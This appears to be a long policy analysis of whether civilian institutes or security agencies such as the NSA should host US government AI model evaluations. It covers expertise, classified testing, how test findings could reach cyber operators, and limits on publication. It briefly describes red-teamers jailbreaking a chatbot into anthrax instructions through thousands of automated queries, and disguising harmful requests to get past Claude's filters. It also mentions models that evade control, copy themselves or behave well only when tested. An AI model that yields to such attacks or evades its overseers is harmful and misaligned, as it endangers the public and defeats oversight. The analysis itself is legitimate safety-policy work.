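For **nuclear weapons**, the people probing the model probably need to know the secrets. NNSA staff did the red-teaming themselves for a year, and the written list came out of that work. A private company could use the list afterwards, so a civilian agency could too. But Commerce has little reason to build a second team of nuclear weapons experts when Energy's laboratories can send theirs to CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce.

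For chemical and biological weapons, a civilian evaluator can borrow or hire more of what it needs. Universities, companies and public health agencies employ many of the relevant scientists, and much of the dangerous information is in published research. Written questions, like those in DualChem, suit the subject fairly well. Secret information would help most in deciding which questions matter, because it can show where past weapons programmes failed and what current groups are trying to obtain. A defence laboratory could score the most sensitive answers.

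UK AISI has some of this expertise on its own staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report, describes the institute's employees as a mix of weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. The reporter watched four of the institute's experts get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so they used software to send it thousands of questions until it answered. Someone with a background in weapons would have to judge whether the instructions were any good, but getting the chatbot to produce them mostly took knowledge of AI.

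Hacking is the risk people most often cite as a reason for using the NSA, but many hacking experts work outside government. UK AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In spring 2026, it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. Experienced cyber operators, brought in as visiting specialists, could say whether such an attack would get past alert defenders and which real targets resemble the simulation.

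A security agency's knowledge of unpublished software flaws is harder to share. The NSA would be very reluctant to put these flaws in a question set, but it could do the scoring. CAISI could send it a list of the flaws a model had found, and the NSA could report how many it already knew about. Unfortunately, this would also reveal to the NSA every flaw on the list that it did not know about.

No agency has all of these specialists. A security agency that took over all the testing would get clearances and secure rooms more easily, but it would still have to borrow much of its expertise, probably from some of the same laboratories that already help CAISI.

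### Classified computers and protection against theft

Some tests have to run on secret networks because the networks are part of what is being tested. In June 2026 an anonymous American official told the Associated Press about one such test, run by Anthropic and intelligence agencies using Mythos. NDTV's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*, which carries the story, reports that the model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours. CAISI could not have run this test without the agencies that control those systems.

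Senator Mark Warner gave a much more alarming account, telling a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. He attributed this to the head of the NSA. The official said that finding the flaws so quickly did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The official's account is probably more reliable because it is more cautious and specific, but neither account comes with published evidence. In either case, the exercise tested the government's networks at least as much as it tested the model.

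Most other classified testing requires only a secure computer to run the model and the secret questions. Security agencies have more of these computers than civilian bodies do, and are building others. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that can process secret nuclear weapons data. Congress has also told the intelligence agencies to set standards for the secure computers on which they test models before acquiring them. That provision, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, applies only to those agencies' own work.

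But civilian evaluators can use someone else's secure computers, and CAISI's agreements with developers already allow for this. They could use those at a federally funded research centre, a nonprofit that works almost entirely for the government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names several with secure facilities and suitable technical staff under existing Defense Department contracts, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and part of MITRE.

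Security agencies are also good at preventing theft. Those that have guarded intercepted messages and warhead designs for decades should be better than a three-year-old institute at keeping testers' notes and models without safeguards from foreign spies.

Security agencies have an imperfect record of protecting secrets, however. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely believe came from the NSA. Other attackers used one of the tools in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals. If testers access a model through the developer's servers, a thief would have to steal it from the developer. The NSA can help companies secure those servers, as the president directed in the June 2026 memorandum, without employing the people who test the models.

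### Loss of control and deceptive behaviour

Some evaluators test for dangers that don't involve an enemy, such as a model evading attempts to control it, copying itself to other computers, or behaving well only because it has noticed that it is being tested. UK AISI studies all of these. Classified threat knowledge adds much less here, because nobody has secret intelligence on how a foreign government solved these problems.

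The secrets that would help most belong to the AI companies, and a security agency would have to ask for them just as a civilian body does. To find out why a model deceives its users, researchers would like to know how the developer trained it and what it was rewarded for. AISI claims privileged access to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the access is fairly general.

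There is also no standard process yet for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The article quotes Sayash Kapoor, who studies these tests, on an agent that books a flight. Older tests would only check whether it booked the right flight, but an agent can do that and still make a huge mistake along the way, so testers need to examine every step. Progress on problems like this will probably come from researchers who can compare methods openly.

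Security agencies could still help. People who investigate moles have thought hard about how to catch someone who behaves well under observation, and experienced hackers would be good at checking whether a model could escape its test environment. Secrecy can also help, because developers might train models on published tests, which the models could then learn to recognise. But a civilian institute can keep its questions private too, as Scale did with DualChem.

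### AI skill, pay and hiring

Good elicitation depends as much on skill with AI as on knowledge of the threat. Civilian institutes seem to have done well at recruiting people with that skill. Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's technical staff among the strongest in Washington. The staff includes Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended.

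Some evidence suggests that the NSA needs outside help. Anthropic reportedly sent it about six engineers to help it use Mythos (SC Media, *Anthropic deploys engineers to NSA to aid Mythos use*). But suppliers often send engineers with a complicated new product, so this shows only that Anthropic knew things about its own model that the NSA wanted to learn. The agency plans to open a new AI centre as part of a reorganisation due to be complete in January 2027 (ExecutiveBiz, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026), so a 2026 judgement of its AI skills could soon be out of date.

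However, the NSA's experts have other work. In spring 2026 the head of the NSA and Cyber Command set up a task force to get commercial models running safely on their most secret networks, and the AI Security Center was to supply most of the task force's technical expertise. If the Center also ran the government's evaluations, it would have to choose between helping its own agency use AI and testing models for everyone else.

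Neither a civilian body nor a security agency can match what AI companies pay. Many UK AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there, and those below its senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year (about $195,000). That salary is generous by British government standards, and a security agency would have trouble offering more.

Background checks for the highest clearances usually take months, and an AI researcher with several job offers may not wait. Security agencies also generally hire only citizens, which rules out many of the world's AI researchers. Xander Davies, who leads a red team at UK AISI, is American. GCHQ requires its staff to be British citizens, so it probably could not have hired him. A civilian institute can let people like Davies start on unclassified work and reserve classified tests for colleagues with clearances.

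This advantage depends on the government letting the institute keep the people it hires. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days as CAISI's director, partly because of hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer, according to Transformer. His successor resigned after a few months. Other researchers at AI companies could reasonably conclude that joining CAISI would put their careers at risk.

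### Comparing staff and budgets

Two widely quoted comparisons of CAISI's funding with UK AISI's appear to conflict. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer wrote that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding.

Reports of CAISI's yearly funding differ mostly in what they count. Transformer includes a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the yearly total to about $15 million. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress, the same amount given in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Federal Budget IQ quotes Congress's wording as "up to" $10 million, so that amount is a ceiling. NIST's own figure is slightly higher, at $11 million, which *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) proposed raising to $28 million in the 2027 financial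 year, partly for testing cyber, chemical and biological threats.

UK AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. At about $1.33 to the pound, that is $88 million.

| CAISI's yearly funding, by way of counting | Amount | UK AISI's funding as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation alone | $10 million | 8.8 |
| NIST's figure before the proposed increase | $11 million | 8.0 |
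| Appropriation plus half of the loan | $15 million | 5.9 |
| NIST's request for 2027 | $28 million | 3.1 |

The gap in staff is smaller. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and, according to Transformer, a workforce more than three times the size of CAISI's, which suggests that CAISI has around 30 people. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The NSA's budget is secret, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison with its AI Security Center.

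Congress could close much of this gap by giving CAISI more money, without moving it. One bill would raise its funding to $20 million, and the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million, slightly more than UK AISI receives. Some of the apparent weakness of civilian hosts may be due to CAISI's current budget of $10 million a year.

### Which institute finds the vulnerabilities?

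Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits both institutes with helping to find weaknesses in the filters that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For example, the institutes found ways to disguise harmful requests and built software that automatically refined its own attacks. One discovery led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of fixing only that weakness. Transformer's observation that developers credited UK AISI with finding vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, concerns documents for a few models released in 2026 and doesn't hold for this earlier work.

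Anthropic mostly attributes the findings to "government red-teamers", so readers cannot tell which institute found what. But CAISI was clearly capable of useful work in 2025.

Anthropic also praised the governments' expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, especially when combined with their machine learning skills. That supports giving civilian testers access to security specialists. However, the weaknesses Anthropic describes were mostly in how the filters processed text, and people could have found them without military secrets. Anthropic had given the testers unprotected versions of its models, details of how the filters worked and the filters' scores, and this access probably helped them more than a security clearance would have.

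### The cuts at CISA

CISA should be the main civilian source of cyber expertise in the classified testing that Trump ordered in June 2026, since it shares responsibility for the benchmark with the NSA and the Treasury. But the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. As of June, CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million.

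The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that often criticises the administration, argues that the Treasury cannot fill the gap because it understands threats to banks but lacks the broader expertise to lead on AI. The NSA mostly avoided steep cuts, although the administration removed some of its leaders in 2025. It may dominate the benchmark simply because it has the most experts left. That would be a practical reason to rely on the NSA for now, but the government could also rebuild CISA.

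## How could test findings pass into operational use?

If the NSA comes to dominate cyber testing, the people who learn most from the tests will work for an agency that also breaks into foreign networks. The worry is that operators, the people who carry out intelligence collection, cyber operations or military action, will use what the evaluators learn. A civilian host makes this harder, but how much harder depends on what an evaluation produces and how an operator could obtain it.

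### What an operator could gain

Capability scores are probably the least useful product. They show which model is best at a kind of work and how often it fails, so they could help an agency decide what to buy. But developers publish many scores, and an agency with access to a model can run its own tests.

Evaluators use risk modelling to estimate who might misuse a model and what those people would attack. An operator could use the results as a rough guide to targets abroad, since foreign banks and power companies use much of the same software as American ones. An intelligence agency might learn little from them, though, because it probably supplied the most sensitive parts.

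Elicitation know-how is more useful, although people discuss it less. An evaluator who wants to know the worst a model could do needs much the same prompts, software tools and fine-tuning as an operator who wants to get the most out of it. The know-how also lasts, because a good way of organising a model's work will often help with the next model too, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value once people install the fix.

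The test tools include simulated networks, private tasks and grading software. An operator could rehearse a mission on the simulated networks, or use the tasks to check whether an AI system is reliable enough for a real one. UK AISI already gives away Inspect, its basic testing software, so an operator would gain mainly from the tasks that testers keep private.

An evaluation can also turn up unknown flaws in real software. Many cyber tests use practice targets with planted flaws, but testers can also give a model real programs to examine. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, shows how quickly such discoveries have grown. Through most of 2025, reported flaws found by AI numbered in the single or double digits. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found over 500 in open-source software, and Anthropic says Mythos has found thousands of serious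 ones.

To break into a computer through a flaw, someone must first write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A sophisticated exploit can take people days or weeks to write, but researchers have already used older models to produce exploits in hours. An operator who learned of a flaw from a test would therefore have less work left to do than a few years ago.

Finally, evaluators can use the model itself before its release, often with reduced safeguards. An operator with the same access would have a tool that rivals couldn't buy yet and that refused fewer requests. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the company can at least cut off access. But UK AISI wants developers to promise not to log its testers' questions. That would keep secret questions from the company, but its records also wouldn't show whether someone had used the model for something other than testing.

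### Routes from the evaluators to the operators

Findings could pass most directly through staff who both test models and support operations. Nobody would have to send the findings, so there would be no request to refuse and probably no record to check. An agency can keep the two groups apart, but the NSA's structure makes this difficult. Its cybersecurity directorate would be the natural place for defensive testing, but Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* describes the directorate as working on both intelligence collection and cyberdefence. In *Hacking Team, Computer Vulnerabilities, and the NSA*, the security writer Schneier recalls once proposing to split the agency's offensive and defensive components, partly to resolve the conflict between them.

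Test findings can pass through a shared commander even if testers and operators never meet. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. Under the June order, he also decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, so he needs to know the benchmark result, whoever ran the test. He would still know that result when planning operations. To prevent this for cyber testing, the president would have to choose a civilian host and also give the decision to someone else.

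The NSA's planned reorganisation could bring the groups closer together. *NSA’s reported restructuring with China-focused organization signals shift toward ‘systemic competition’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays American press reports that Rudd wants new organisations for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, partly to get intelligence to battlefields faster. If the AI organisation serves the other four, the arrangement may be efficient, but it will make test findings harder to keep away from operations.

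Findings can also reach operational use through specialists on loan to a civilian host. The host can control which documents they take back to their own agency, but not what they remember. The same is true of senior staff who move between institutions, as UK AISI's interim director did when he returned to GCHQ.

An interagency taskforce deliberately spreads methods among its members. The members of TRAINS, including the NSA and the Pentagon's digital and AI office, develop tests together, and NIST describes their contributions without mentioning limits on how they may use what they learn. Agencies also benefit from working together. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) describes guidance published in October by CAISI, CISA and the NSA AI Security Center, which had by then been renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center. The guidance tells organisations what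 to do when an AI agent gets around its controls during training or testing. All three agencies had relevant experience, so a joint guide made more sense than three separate ones.

An operator without any of these connections can formally request a finding. This is slower, but it leaves a written record and gives someone a chance to refuse. Commerce could refuse the NSA, though it would find it much harder to refuse the president.

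The last route is to buy the model after the tests are over. The developer then knows who its customer is and can negotiate terms. The buyer gets the model's abilities, but not necessarily the evaluators' prompts or the flaws they found. The NSA is trying to buy faster. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, the NSA's deputy director said the agency was using "other transaction authorities" for its highest priorities. These agreements avoid many of the usual rules for government contracts.

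The table compares three ways of hosting a test. The first is partly imaginary, because CAISI already works with the NSA through TRAINS.

| Route | CAISI alone | CAISI with NSA participants | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same staff | Closed | Open if participants also support operations | Open unless the agency separates the teams |
| Shared chain of command | Closed, except for cyber results that the NSA's director needs | Closed for CAISI's staff; open for the NSA's | Open |
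| Staff on loan | Closed | Open | Not needed |
| Interagency taskforce | Closed | Open | Open to other members |
| Formal request | Open | Open | Not needed within the agency |
| Purchase after testing | Open | Open | Open |

When intelligence staff take part in testing, a civilian host therefore blocks fewer of the ways findings can reach operational use than its name suggests. Commerce still employs most of the team and can decide what to do with the results, which is a safeguard, but it can't keep the NSA from learning what the NSA's own people saw.

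Findings could take different routes at other host agencies. Dstl's scientists don't run military operations, but they work for the same ministry as the armed forces, so a defence minister could direct both. Specialists at a nuclear-weapons laboratory might see an idea in a model's answer that would help with their own country's warheads. France's ANSSI has no spies on its staff, so findings would have to leave the agency to reach any.

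### A hypothetical example with ten flaws

Suppose a model under test finds ten unknown flaws in common software, each in a different company's product. No government has reported a case quite like this. The numbers below are invented to show how a host agency's choices affect everyone who uses the software.

**CAISI alone.** CAISI's evaluators have no operations to support, so they have little reason to keep the flaws secret. They could report them to the ten software makers directly or through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the government launched in July 2026 under the June order. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

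Reporting flaws through Gold Eagle would let more people know about them. American Banker asked who would get the clearinghouse's data and what they could use it for. Even if CAISI reports flaws directly to the makers, the NSA might learn of them through the government's review of whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence or operations. *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* says the review covers civilian staff, and FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) says the NSA keeps the review's records.

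A civilian host can also be slow because it lacks staff. Gold Eagle takes in reports through a system at Carnegie Mellon University, and Katie Moussouris, an expert on flaw disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the team there could not afford enough analysts. Reports could wait weeks or months. She also said that a central store of unfixed flaws would be a "juicy target" for foreign hackers.

**CAISI with NSA participants.** In this case, two NSA specialists are present when the model finds the flaws. CAISI can still tell the software makers that day, but the NSA also knows about the flaws and can exploit them until users install the fixes. When exploits took weeks to write, the NSA might not have had time to do this. Now that a model can help write one in hours, even a short head start could be useful.

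The specialists might ask CAISI to wait. They could have a good reason, such as fixing military computers first, or they could want time for an operation. CAISI's staff would find it difficult to tell which, especially if the explanation was classified. CAISI is also a small centre that needs the NSA's help with its next test, so it would be reluctant to argue.

If the NSA hosts the test, its own evaluators find the flaws and the agency controls who hears about them first. It might well tell the makers. In July 2026, the NSA joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese bodies in issuing guidance on how companies should work with outsiders who report flaws (Inside Privacy, 2026). The Century Foundation quotes the NSA's 2015 statement that it had disclosed 91% of the vulnerabilities that went through its internal review. At that rate, it would report about nine of the ten flaws and keep one.

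But the percentage doesn't measure how long the agency waited before disclosing the flaws. An agency could use every flaw for months and still disclose them all eventually. A report carried by Lincoln Daily News in 2015 warned that the NSA's reassurances might be misleading because the agency often uses such flaws.

### Counting the days of exposure

One way to compare these outcomes is to count flaw-days, where a flaw-day is one flaw left open for one day. Assume that each maker needs 20 days to produce a fix after someone reports the flaw, that every user installs the fix immediately, and that the count starts when the model finds the flaws.

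| When the makers learn of the flaws | Calculation | Flaw-days |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at once | 10 × 20 | 200 |
| All ten after 30 days | 10 × (30 + 20) | 500 |
| Nine at once and one after a year | (9 × 20) + (365 + 20) | 565 |

If a host finds ten flaws and waits 30 days to tell the makers, it adds 300 flaw-days of exposure, where a flaw-day is one flaw left unfixed for one day. The added exposure is the same whether the makers need 5 days or 50 to fix the flaws, because the delay comes before they start work. Keeping just one flaw secret for a year adds 365 flaw-days, so a host that discloses 90% of what it finds could still leave people more exposed than one that discloses everything a month late.

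Flaw-days measure the opportunity for attack rather than the damage done. A flaw does no harm while nobody else knows about it, so the danger depends on how soon an enemy finds it independently. Suppose an enemy has a 1% chance per day of finding each flaw, independent of the others. On average, the enemy would find about 1.8 of the ten before the fixes arrived if the makers heard at once, about 4.0 if they heard after 30 days, and about 2.6 if the host withheld one for a year. On this measure, delaying all ten is worse than withholding one, because withholding one flaw can add at most one discovery.

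The 1% figure is a guess, but AI should push the true figure up. If one commercial model can find a flaw, its competitors will probably soon be able to find it too, followed by downloadable models. Some flaws may already be known to others when a test finds them. The security company Mandiant said in March 2026 that fixes were arriving an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Any host therefore has a weaker case for keeping an AI-discovered flaw secret than for keeping one that took a brilliant specialist a year to find.

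Users also take a long time to install fixes, which adds the same exposure in each case. These delays don't depend directly on which agency hosts the evaluators. CAISI could hold a report for 30 days, and the NSA could send one out the same afternoon. Placement matters because the NSA has an operational reason to wait and CAISI, on its own, does not.

### What the NSA has done with Mythos

In spring 2026 Axios reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or for developing autonomous weapons. The NSA was among roughly 40 organisations with access to Mythos. Axios did not know how the NSA was using the model, but most of the other organisations were looking for flaws in their own systems.

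Later reports suggest that the agency went further. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, writes that it first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for vulnerabilities in Microsoft systems, and by June had begun exploring offensive use. The claim about offensive use comes from anonymous sources cited by the Financial Times. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026), those sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

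The same sources did not know whether the Anthropic engineers inside the NSA were only helping it use and customise the model or also assisting live operations. According to TechSpot, the agency would neither confirm nor deny the report. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the headlines about "offensive cyber operations" suggest.

In August the New York Times gave a more cautious account, which DiMolfetta relayed. Current and former officials said the NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model identified weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

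The second experiment shows how little can separate testing from operational use. If an agency tests how well a model finds weaknesses in a Russian network, a capable model will give the agency a list of those weaknesses. It is unclear whether the NSA examined live foreign systems or copies of them, but in either case the experimenters would have had a result that an operator could want.

### British access through UK AISI

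Axios did not name the British agencies that said they had access to Mythos through UK AISI or describe what they did with the model, and there seems to be no fuller public account. The agencies may have been helping the institute test the model, which would be an ordinary use of outside expertise. They may also have been trying it out for their own work.

On the second reading, a civilian evaluator supplied an intelligence agency with a model that the public could not buy. The institute has no intelligence mission and was part of the science ministry at the time. Anthropic may have been happy with this, and nothing in the report suggests that anyone broke an agreement. But a developer that wants only evaluators to use its unreleased model needs to say so in the agreement, whichever part of government hosts the evaluator.

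In the United States, operators got Mythos before some civilian defenders did. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI had the model but CISA did not. CPO Magazine has since mentioned reports that CISA was using the model to look for weaknesses in government code and networks.

### What Cyber Command and the NSA want

Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios that the command intended to test and deploy the strongest models it could get, whoever made them. The command was building systems that would let its operators switch between models, including Chinese open-source ones. In 2026 it had dedicated funding for AI for the first time, and Novotny's job covered both offensive and defensive operations.

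Novotny also described a process much like an evaluation, in which the command would tell a model what it must not attack, such as hospitals and schools, and then check that it obeyed. He ruled out letting a model operate without human oversight. If a civilian institute has a good test of whether an AI agent stays within its instructions, Cyber Command would have an obvious use for it, and using it could help protect civilians near a target.

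Novotny has since left the post. Defense One reports that Ronzelle Green, from the government's mapping and satellite-imagery agency, succeeded him. Novotny's statements are good evidence of what the command planned in spring 2026, but Green may change those plans.

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August. DiMolfetta notes that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, installing it on government computers, or receiving it for security tests. Kosiba did not say which companies were involved or whether any had supplied an unreleased model.

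The ambiguity is a problem because the NSA was setting up the government's voluntary testing programme at the same time. A developer that hears Kosiba's request can't easily tell whether he is asking as a tester, a customer or both. He said that people would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. That is reassuring about illegal surveillance, but not for a developer that objects to some lawful uses, as Anthropic did.

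### Is there a public case of an operator using a test finding?

The cases above all concern access to a model, not the use of a test finding. An operator using a finding might, for example, break into a network through a flaw that an evaluation found or apply prompts that evaluators developed. As of early December 2026, no public report appears to document an American or British operator using a finding from a government AI evaluation in this way.

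The closest example is the NSA, which reportedly went from checking its own systems with Mythos to exploring offensive uses. What its staff learned from the checks presumably helped with the later work. But they were learning from their own use of a model that Anthropic had given the agency, and the reports do not connect this to CAISI's tests or the June order's framework.

The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no agency has used a test finding in an operation, because an agency would classify the operation and probably the flaw too. Outsiders also can't check whether the new framework forbids such use. The June order allows for conditions on "use", but the White House had not released the framework's text when CBS News covered it in September.

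Access to a model is easier to take back than test findings. DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the administration's own export-control dispute with Anthropic. The agency's staff would still have known about any flaws or useful prompts they had already found.

### Why some people may not mind

Operators can often get the same abilities without evaluators' help. In a letter to the government, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives said Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek. Aspen Digital reports that a researcher has already found new vulnerabilities with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The government is also collecting flaws on a much larger scale through Gold Eagle. White House officials said it would use Mythos and other closed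 models to look for them, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*.

This reply is strong for flaws and scores, because keeping the ten flaws CAISI found from the NSA achieves little if the NSA can use a purchased model to examine the same software. It is weaker for an unreleased model with reduced safeguards, which the agency can't buy. It also doesn't address the developer's consent. A company that sells a model to the NSA can refuse certain uses, or at least argue about them, whereas a company that lends a model for a safety test may never know that an operator benefited.

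Defenders also need many of the same findings. By early December 2026, American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some of the cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office assessed the discoveries with the companies and saw no immediate, widespread threat. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA also told agencies that run national security systems to upgrade their encryption and isolate equipment they couldn't fix at once. The NSA could not have given that advice properly without knowing about the discoveries.

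The NSA also breaks codes, so the same discoveries might help it read foreign messages, though there is no public evidence that it has used them this way. A rule withholding the discoveries from the NSA to prevent such use would also have withheld them from the people protecting American military networks. For findings like these, restricting what the agency may do with the information makes more sense than withholding it.

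Some operational use is also lawful and popular. In his opening statement to a Senate committee, Rudd described "hunt forward" missions, in which Cyber Command specialists work with partner countries to look for intruders on their networks. The specialists carried out more than two dozen of these missions in 2025. If an evaluation revealed a better way to spot intruders, it would be hard to explain to a partner country why the specialists could not use it.

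Offensive use is more controversial. The American government has used software flaws offensively since at least the 1990s, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The best-known case is Stuxnet, which the NSA and its Israeli counterpart developed to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, using previously unknown flaws in Microsoft and Siemens software. People who approve of that operation may welcome model tests that find more such flaws. But while the attackers kept the flaws secret, other users of the same software were also exposed.

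## How does the host affect publication, independence and cooperation?

Outsiders cannot tell whether evaluators tested a model well, or what officials did with the results, unless the host publishes something or lets someone inspect its work. In 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, removed one of its directors and reportedly began to direct its staff, while CAISI stayed in the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. A civilian host may therefore not be as open or as hard to pressure as people usually expect.

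### What CAISI published before June 2026

CAISI's public reports on individual models were mostly about Chinese ones. In November 2025, for example, it tested an open-weight model from Moonshot AI on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes the model as the most capable Chinese one at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models. CAISI also reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. NIST published guidance that other testers could use on the statistics of evaluating language models and on monitoring AI systems after release.

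These reports covered only a small part of CAISI's evaluations, so the centre was already keeping most of its results private. It probably found Chinese models easier to write about because criticising them would not upset an American company that voluntarily shares its unreleased models. Any comparison with a security host should start from this fairly modest publication record.

### The instruction to stop

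On June 9, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the story, adds that CAISI kept testing models internally and working with other agencies.

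The only reason the story gives for the halt is the need to implement the order. One possible justification is that three agencies were about to set a secret threshold for cyber capabilities, and someone might have estimated it by comparing CAISI's public hacking scores with the list of models that the NSA labelled. That would be a fair reason to hold back cyber results for a while, but a poor one for holding back results on a model's scientific knowledge or political censorship.

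Some officials took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over evaluation. They were annoyed that the order seemed to give a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together.

### Two letters from Congress

On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and credited CAISI with exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid them. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two organisations to work together. He asked only that CAISI be allowed to continue its work alongside other agencies and to publish "to the extent possible".

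Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, was more confrontational. He wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 and asked for answers by September 1. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published his questions:

1. Why had the administration removed CAISI's leaders, taken down its page about testing agreements and blocked its reports?
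2. How would Commerce respond to the security problems that testers had found in Kimi K3, Moonshot's newest model?
3. How would it measure the risks of Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
4. Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship?

The last question was awkward for the administration because Trump's own AI Action Plan required CAISI to study whether Chinese models followed the Communist Party's talking points and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". Khanna cited reports that the centre had dropped this subject from its latest publications.

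Neither letter obliged anyone to answer. Khanna was in the House minority and could not issue a subpoena, though Democratic committee chairs will be able to from January 2027. In the autumn, the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### What CAISI has published since

The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but it did not stop entirely. Its NIST web page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, a week after the Journal's story. On July 23 CAISI published a joint report with UK AISI, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In October it contributed to the guidance on AI agents that get around their controls.

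The joint report gives detailed results. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the British institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The testers also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

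Readers can check claims against figures like these. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that the model can complete the attack but is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Other researchers can run ExploitBench themselves. Readers of Khanna's letter can also see that he quoted the finding about safeguards but left out that Kimi K3 was far behind the American leaders at hacking.

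These later publications either concern Chinese models or give general advice, and none assesses an American company's model. The White House may have relaxed its instruction for reports that help it compete with China. It may also have found it harder to stop a joint report that the British could have published alone. Both are guesses, but they fit what was published.

### How much of a test needs to be secret?

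Some findings are dangerous to publish. If CAISI released the prompts that got a model to write a working exploit, attackers could copy them. Developers could train on published questions, which would make later scores unreliable, and a developer that knew the NSA's threshold could aim to score just below it. Even a summary can help a criminal choose a model. The Kimi K3 report disclosed weak safeguards four days before Moonshot was due to release the model's files. The added danger was probably small, since a criminal could have discovered the weakness by asking the model for help.

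Secrecy also does harm. A bank that doesn't know what a new model can do cannot prepare for it, and researchers cannot find mistakes in a test they have never seen. A flawed test could pass a dangerous model or delay a harmless one.

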